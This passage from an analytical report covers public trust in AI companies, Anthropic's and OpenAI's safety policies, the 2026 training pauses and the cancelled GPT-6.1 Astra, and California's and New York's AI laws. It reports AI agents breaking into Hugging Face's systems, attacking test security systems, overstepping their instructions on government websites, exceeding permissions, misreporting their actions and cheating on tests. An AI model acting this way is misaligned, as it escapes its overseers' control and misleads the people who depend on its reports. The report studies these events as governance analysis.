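An experiment on warning labels comes closer to measuring trust, although it concerns a product and not a company. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with its users too readily. Some saw a banner warning them about this. The banner lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations, which means the average person who saw it was less trusting than about 57% of those who saw no label. It lowered trust in the chatbot's performance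 by 0.11 standard deviations. A banner that only disclosed that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on trust.

The warnings did little to change how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. This fits the polls, which find both distrust of AI and heavy use of it. If public warnings work the same way, they might lower the trust people report to pollsters without much changing how people use chatbots.

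Research on false news offers indirect evidence on whether the source of a warning matters. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 people false information with a warning label from a social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI system. All four labels lowered trust in the information. The AI's label worked slightly better than the others, mainly because it was more effective among people who distrusted news organisations. An insider's warning about AI might likewise have the most effect on people who distrust the usual messengers, such as journalists and politicians. But Horne's participants judged one piece of information, which is simpler than judging a company.

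None of these results shows that an effect lasts, and evidence from another field suggests that it might not. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders shifted people's responses by 7.3 percentage points immediately after a conversation. At a later follow-up, the effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. AI persuaders had a larger effect, but it also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

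Unlike a single conversation, weeks of news coverage can repeat a warning before people forget it. Still, a poll taken in the week of a famous resignation probably overstates the lasting effect on trust. To test insiders' influence directly, a researcher could show people the same warning, attributed to an employee, an academic or an executive, then measure their trust in the company that day and a month later.

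### Before and after September 2026

Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, and Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction became news within days. Several pollsters surveyed Americans about AI earlier in the year and again soon after these events. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

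| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% in September |
| AI is advancing too quickly (Pew), or too fast (AP-NORC) | 63% in February | 64% in October |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Morning Consult) | 39% in August | 44% in September |

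The first three rows show almost no change. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since polling on the question began in March, but two polls of that size can differ by nearly 4 points by chance. The third row compares results from two pollsters who worded the question slightly differently.

The clearest change is the five-point rise in the last row, which concerns what AI will be able to do. The September survey had 7,613 respondents, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. One possible reason is that people who hear a researcher warn of extinction from superintelligence conclude that AI may soon become very powerful, whether or not they come to distrust the researcher's employer. Other news about AI's abilities could also have caused the rise.

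In a different survey series, opinion of AI improved soon afterwards. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September. In a survey on October 1 to 5, the figures were 46% and 45%. Among Republicans, net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable) fell from +17 points in December 2025 to −1 in September, then rose to +15 in October. Older men showed a similar dip and recovery.

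If the September dip was a reaction to the warnings, most of it faded within weeks, as the persuasion research would suggest. Republicans may also have taken their lead from President Trump, who called the warnings a hoax and met AI executives at the White House in late September. Part of the dip may instead have been chance, since the samples for groups such as older men are fairly small.

Polls about extinction are even harder to compare, because the answers depend so much on the wording:

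- In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the share who answered somewhat or very likely as 53%.
- Between September 13 and 15, 2026, Public First asked 2,064 adults a similar question for Politico. In Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.
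- Quinnipiac found in September that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Politico's figures can't be soundly compared with YouGov's 53% from a year earlier. Politico added its three groups together and reported that 63% of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, which would suggest a rise of 10 points. Leaving out the people who saw only a moderate risk lowers the figure to 37%, which would suggest a fall of 16 points.

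### Why the polls can't isolate the insiders

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If the warnings had changed the minds of 1 in 20 of those people, and no one else's, the national figure would have moved by about 3.5 points. That shift would represent millions of people, but it could easily go undetected in a comparison of one ordinary poll before the warnings and one after.

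Few people seem to have followed the details. Navigator Research found that in early October, after weeks of coverage, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei and 65% with Sam Altman. People can pick up the idea that those who build AI are afraid of it without knowing any executive's name, but they might not notice which company an insider had criticised, or whether the complaint was about rushed tests, superintelligence or advertising.

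Many people who followed the news heard the same warning from insiders and executives at about the same time. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all said they favoured a slower pace. A drop in trust could therefore have come from Coxon's criticism or from the executives' agreement that the danger was real. Their agreement could also have raised trust among people who took it as a sign that the companies were listening.

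The break-in at Hugging Face in July was also still in the news, and it gave people a reason to distrust OpenAI that did not depend on anyone's opinion. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, the highest figure for any danger listed. The figure for extinction, the main subject of the September warnings, was the lowest, at 33%. If insiders were the main influence on public opinion, extinction would probably have ranked higher.

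Far more people worry about AI taking jobs than about it causing extinction. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and job losses were the most common fear in every state in Anthropic's late 2025 survey. Someone who lost work to a chatbot in September would probably have become more negative about AI even if they had never heard of Coxon.

Data centres are another local and practical source of hostility. About two-thirds of people in the ABC poll opposed building new ones in the United States. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll from September in which about 60% of voters supported limits on data centres. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about half in 2025. A voter who is angry about electricity bills may tell a pollster that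 AI is bad for society, and the answer won't show that the bills were the reason.

Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not show whether insiders' distrust lowers public trust. In the October survey, 71% of active news consumers were hearing negative stories about AI, compared with 60% of passive ones. But people who follow the news closely differ in age, education and politics, and they also hear more about break-ins, layoffs and data centres. A pollster could get closer to an answer by interviewing the same people shortly before and after a resignation in a week with little other AI news, but September 2026 had no such week.

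### Is lower trust a harm?

Lower trust is harmful only if the companies deserved the trust they lost. If a company tests its models badly, people who trust it less are judging it more accurately, and they may check its chatbot's answers more carefully or support stricter rules. But people who lose trust in a company that tests well may ignore sound advice or oppose a useful product for no good reason. Deciding how much trust a company deserves requires evidence about the company itself, since polls measure only how much people trust it.

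If half of AI companies test their models well, a person who trusts all of them is wrong about half, and so is a person who trusts none. Sweeping warnings about the industry can move the public from trusting every company to trusting none without making anyone better informed. They can also weaken the commercial reward for careful testing, because careful companies then lose as much trust as careless ones. A specific claim, such as that OpenAI ran certain tests without monitoring them, is more useful because it helps people tell companies apart.

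A company can also keep public trust high by keeping its employees quiet. OpenAI's old exit agreements may have done this until 2024, because former staff risked losing a lot of money if they criticised the company. Public trust may have fallen after the agreements became known and more people spoke up. If so, people were better informed than before, so it would be odd to count the fall in trust as a loss.

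Admitting a fault or delaying a model could raise or lower public trust in a company. Most people say they want more caution. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But *Trust in AI* (2024), a research review, notes that users may trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines.

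The effect of OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on trust depends heavily on why people think the company did it. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI is a careful company, and that a careful company would cancel a model like that 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. The cancellation should raise their estimate to about 63%. But if they think any company would have cancelled the model so soon after a public scandal, their estimate should stay at 30%. Either way, they have also learned that OpenAI trained a model that its own staff found deceptive, which is a reason to be more wary of the next one.

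## Do company safety policies hold when rivals move ahead?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing AI if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that stopping alone would mostly help less careful rivals. Over the next nine months, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training anyway, and OpenAI cancelled a release. Only one decision to wait clearly followed from a written policy. The others came after an incident, a bad test result or, in one case, an executive's decision to be more careful.

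### How the promise to pause became optional

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. If the company could not put them in place in time, it had to pause development and release. Anthropic described the early sets of safeguards in detail, including AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but left the later ones largely undefined because the models that would need them were several generations away.

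The policy had an exception for rivals' conduct from the beginning, and the second version made it much broader, according to GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

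Many people still thought the promise to pause was binding, and GovAI criticises Anthropic for not correcting them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has called the commitment "implied". But Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which most readers would understand as a promise.

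Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026) removed that language. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That adds little, because any company is free to pause. The next two updates, the second effective May 26, did not restore the commitment.

The timing of the rewrite is awkward for Anthropic because the change removed a formal requirement that might soon have applied. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but acknowledged that the possibility was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that could compress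 two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so it did not stop examining the problem.

### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier companies do. If Anthropic paused and the others didn't, less careful companies would build the leading models, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do useful safety research.

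The argument depends heavily on how rivals and governments would respond. In Gan's model, rivals partly follow when one company slows down, so stopping alone helps, but much less than a common rule would. GovAI adds that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted others to address the collective-action problem.

The answer also depends on whether Anthropic needs to be in the lead to influence the industry. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says it spreads good practice partly through recruiting. When people join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence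 encourages others to race too.

Anthropic had practical reasons as well. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Other companies and governments have little reason to act on evidence this unclear.

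A single company might also have been unable to provide some of the later safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the American research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate the danger of its models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so managers who wanted neither had a motive to read ambiguous test results as falling below it. Removing those consequences makes it easier for the company to admit that a model is dangerous, but also to proceed anyway.

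### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. These include filters on conversations, limits on access and security against theft. If a model reaches the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, meaning it might manipulate how its successors are trained or used, Anthropic promises to describe the model's abilities and how the company monitors them.

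The stricter measures are now recommendations for the industry. One is to protect models from theft by hackers working for a government. Another is that developers of models above certain levels of ability should present a "strong argument" that these models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will try to advance these recommendations, but it does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

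According to GovAI, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost.

The new rule changes the starting point, which may matter more than the conditions themselves. Under the old rule, a company starts with strict safeguards and may relax them if its rival is lax. If two companies both follow that rule, neither gives the other a reason to relax, so both stay strict. If both follow the new rule, each starts with weaker safeguards and waits for the other to strengthen its own first, so both may keep the weaker ones.

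A clear lead could break that deadlock, but such leads are rare. Amodei has said that US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The condition therefore has the least effect when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut safeguards.

GovAI's researchers reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and possibly brought in regulators, whereas publishing a report that admits to a high risk and explains why the company is going ahead will probably attract much less attention. The researchers also worry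 that companies that copied Anthropic's original policy may weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

GovAI would have liked Anthropic to make more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before the release of very capable models. These would have been a fairly small burden for Anthropic. GovAI also argues that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

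GovAI, however, thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about commercial pressure than to retain a promise it would not honour. GovAI's researchers had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They welcome the regular risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them, including one to launch research projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems.

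GovAI is probably right that making a false promise is worse than openly refusing to make one. But the new arrangement still depends mostly on Anthropic's account of itself, since the company chooses the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI gave rivals a similarly prominent place in its safety policy before Anthropic did, adding a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

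This is better designed than a general permission to respond to competition. OpenAI starts with its full safeguards, and having to announce a change would expose it to criticism. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it may know little about them.

Other companies' 2025 frameworks differ in how they account for rivals. In its February framework, Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. Anthropic later took a similar approach. Meta's framework, also from February, applies its most serious danger threshold to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model might not count if a rival's model already makes the attack possible. xAI's August framework sets a numerical limit, which is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests.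 That limit does not change when a rival's safeguards get worse, although xAI chooses which requests to test.

A standard that compares a model with those already available can let risk build up gradually. If each company may release a model up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market, eight releases could more than double the maximum danger, even though each looks like a small step. An exception for rivals therefore needs a fixed upper limit. OpenAI's requirement to consider the overall risk comes closer to such a limit than a comparison with the latest release does.

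### OpenAI's summer pause

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then reviewed this work case by case and restarted what it could make safe.

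OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, but continued smaller runs and tests.

A second problem arose on August 7, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Critical" is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model at that level until the company had worked out further safeguards.

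The order of events suggests that the break-in, rather than the framework, led to the two-week pause. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), dates the pause to July, before the finding about Astra. OpenAI says the pause followed the break-in but has not given exact dates. It told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent.

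The framework had a clearer effect on Astra's release. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development, restricted its use inside the company and strengthened its protections against misuse. In one trial based on the Hugging Face incident, testers gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

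The delay was fairly short, however. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. It launched Astra on September 3, just under four weeks after the first finding, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) alongside it.

This could be seen as the policy working, since OpenAI found a danger, reduced it and then released the model. A less generous reading is that OpenAI decided for itself when the danger was low enough, with Anthropic's newest model already on sale. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during those weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still theoretical. That is a good reason to update it, but a company has a conflict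 of interest when it revises a rule that is delaying its best model.

OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, but estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Unlike a two-week pause, which happens once, the extra computing will continue for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitors on.

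### Anthropic pauses too

In mid-August, Anthropic was still citing its safety guardrails to explain why its approach had not changed. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute.

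Anthropic built a system that monitors a model's actions, stops anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test, and alerts staff. It also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, when they would otherwise have been improving products for customers.

Both companies had reasons to advertise their caution. They were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan thought they now seemed to be competing to look more alert to danger without losing customers to each other. In early August, Senator Bernie Sanders said the Senate might act against AI companies that refused to slow down. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its slowdown little more than a week later.

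OpenAI paused training again in late September. It had been reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents, while searching US government websites, went beyond what people had asked them to do. One group of agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Others found keys for accessing data at the Department of Education. Neither incident appeared to expose private information. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing the review and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also expected to have to pause again.

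These incidents were much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have become more willing to stop. But it had also just faced two months of public criticism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had called the earlier pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable slowdowns instead of "ad hoc decisions".

### The cancelled model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its instructions and permissions, and on how it told users what kind of work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model did not always accurately disclose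 its actions.

This is good evidence that a safety test can stop a release during a close race. OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Its annual developer conference was due to begin the next day, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier.

The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than it might seem, though. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. A spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited only a few weeks longer than originally planned for a better model.

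Even a company that cared only about sales would have had good reason to hold back this model, because customers dislike a coding agent that exceeds its permissions or misreports its work. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased its customers but put other people at risk.

Jain referred to "an extremely high bar" for release but didn't cite a published threshold. Outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have set the bar as high before the summer's incidents.

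### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is the best example of a company slowing down without a new incident. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

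Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and kept selling its existing models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which it had released on November 9. But it held back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

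Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay looks smaller compared with Anthropic's recent pace. METR had estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, which it did not, the other 46 weeks at double speed would have equaled 92 weeks of progress at the old speed.

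Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), they modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Delaying one stage of one company's work can have such a small effect because research continues meanwhile, existing models keep improving through further training, and other companies do not stop. The estimate comes from a forecasting model and could be wrong by a large factor, but even ten times the effect would be 20 to 30 days.

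The delay could still have been useful, because better protection against theft could prevent serious harm even if the next model arrives only three days later. But the benefit would come mainly from what Anthropic did with the six weeks, and outsiders have little evidence about that yet.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay itself either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining begins. The delay was probably real, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October 26 filing for its sale of shares, citing the risk of theft, and would face legal trouble if that statement were false. Since the filing came before the debate of late November, the delay was also less of a response to that debate than the headlines implied.

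Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, only 11 days after they began trading. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but some funds also had to buy the shares because the company was about to join widely followed share indexes. The rise therefore can't show what the delay was worth, although it suggests that investors were not very worried about losing six weeks.

### Proposals to slow down together

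All of these pauses left the other companies free to continue. In the autumn, company leaders increasingly argued for a joint slowdown. OpenAI's earlier statement endorsing the employees' July letter on pacing AI development, reproduced by thezvi, had placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". By September, Sam Altman and Amodei both wanted the industry to slow down. Anthropic called for a mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective". Lawfulness matters because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

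Amodei's proposals of November 30 relied on the government to enforce a slower pace. He wanted a law to block companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless their safety and security had improved to match. He also proposed that every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own 14 days. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check what companies were doing. Those checks could solve the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where rivals keep racing because they find out too slowly whether the others have stopped.

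On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the two men suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

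Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token passage. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

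Under such an agreement, companies might promise not to train a model with a perplexity below 3 on a shared set of texts until they had shown that they could control it. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate. The companies would have to correct for differences in how their models divide words into tokens, and they would all have to use the same texts, because technical writing and casual conversation are not equally predictable.

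Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. For example, a company might deliberately make a model slightly worse at predicting the agreed texts but no worse at writing software or breaking into computers.

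Kaplan also thought that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Employees at both companies had already blamed reinforcement learning for teaching models to cheat on tests, so the limit could encourage a more worrying kind of progress than the kind it slowed. Perplexity might still be useful alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities, but a company could comply with a limit based on perplexity alone and still build a dangerous model.

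A joint slowdown also had powerful opponents, including Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use for training, so it would lose business if they trained less. President Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead. His position weakens any plan that needs government enforcement, and companies would have difficulty enforcing a slowdown themselves.

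Promises that depend on everyone else agreeing are also easy to make. Tech Trenches described an earlier pledge by Anthropic, which applied only if every rival did the same, as one that "never has to be kept". Anthropic's six-week delay was short, but it did not depend on rivals agreeing, so it is somewhat better evidence that the company means what it says.

### Rules, incidents or publicity?

The decisions of 2026 differ in what led to them and in whether a written policy called for them.

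| Decision | What led to it | Did a written policy call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Tests of hacking ability | No, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in | Apparently not |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Two incidents reported in July | Apparently not |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra | Tests of hacking ability | Yes |
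| OpenAI pauses training again | Agents' conduct on government websites | Apparently not |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of conduct and honesty | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | A wish to be more careful | Apparently not |

Incidents led to all three training pauses, while test results led companies to hold back the three models. The policies probably contributed to the decisions about those models, since they commit companies to run many of these tests. A company that never measures a model's hacking ability can't delay the model because of it. The policies therefore seem to influence decisions mostly by producing evidence, and only occasionally by dictating what a company must do with it.

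The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of the incidents themselves. The best comparison is within OpenAI, whose staff let a test continue after the alert in June. The company paused training only after the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced publicly. The break-in was also far more serious than the June alert, so publicity may not be why OpenAI paused. But by September, when the whole industry was under scrutiny, much milder incidents were enough to stop training.

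Written commitments have worked best when the burden was manageable. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because its policy required them, and it found the burden reasonable. When later requirements began to look too burdensome to meet alone, it changed the policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasted that retreat with OpenAI's decision to slow down, a reversal of the two companies' reputations. Yet OpenAI's rule held for less than four weeks before the company judged that it had met the rule's requirements.

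The hardest test of a safety policy is a long required delay when a rival has just moved ahead and no recent scandal gives executives another reason to be careful. None of the seven cases meets all these conditions. Astra comes closest, but its delay was short and came straight after the worst incident in OpenAI's history. Until a company waits under these conditions, its promise to do so deserves only modest confidence, especially if the company can rewrite that promise on its own.

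## What do laws and agreements require before release?

Laws can make companies test more than they would choose to, and can hold their rivals to the same standard. But neither California's law nor the European Union's requires AI companies to get government permission before releasing a model. California requires large companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU goes further and expects outsiders to test the most advanced models. Two agreements from autumn 2026, the White House accord and the Paris Call, include promises of outside checks but no penalties.

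| Instrument | Testing before release | Who tests, and for how long | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Whatever the company's framework promises | The company decides | The public, in summary | Only the company | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
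| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Yes, for the most advanced models | The company and usually outsiders, with at least 20 business days for most tests | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The company, though the European Commission can restrict a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Monitoring, with no set tests | An internal team and an outside auditor | A committee of the company's board | Only the company | None |
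| Paris Call (voluntary) | Some independent testing | Outside evaluators | The public, if the results are not sensitive | Only the company | None announced |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and review the results before a release.

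By the day a company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card. The law doesn't list any tests or set a minimum testing time, so a company whose framework promised two weeks of testing by its own staff could apparently comply by doing that.

The law mainly makes a company's own promises enforceable. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That would permit a change like Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state could fine them for breaking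 any promise in their frameworks.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face might have counted only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and if this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not have counted. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

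New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write further rules. New York's requirements could therefore still become stricter than California's.

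Both laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The European Union

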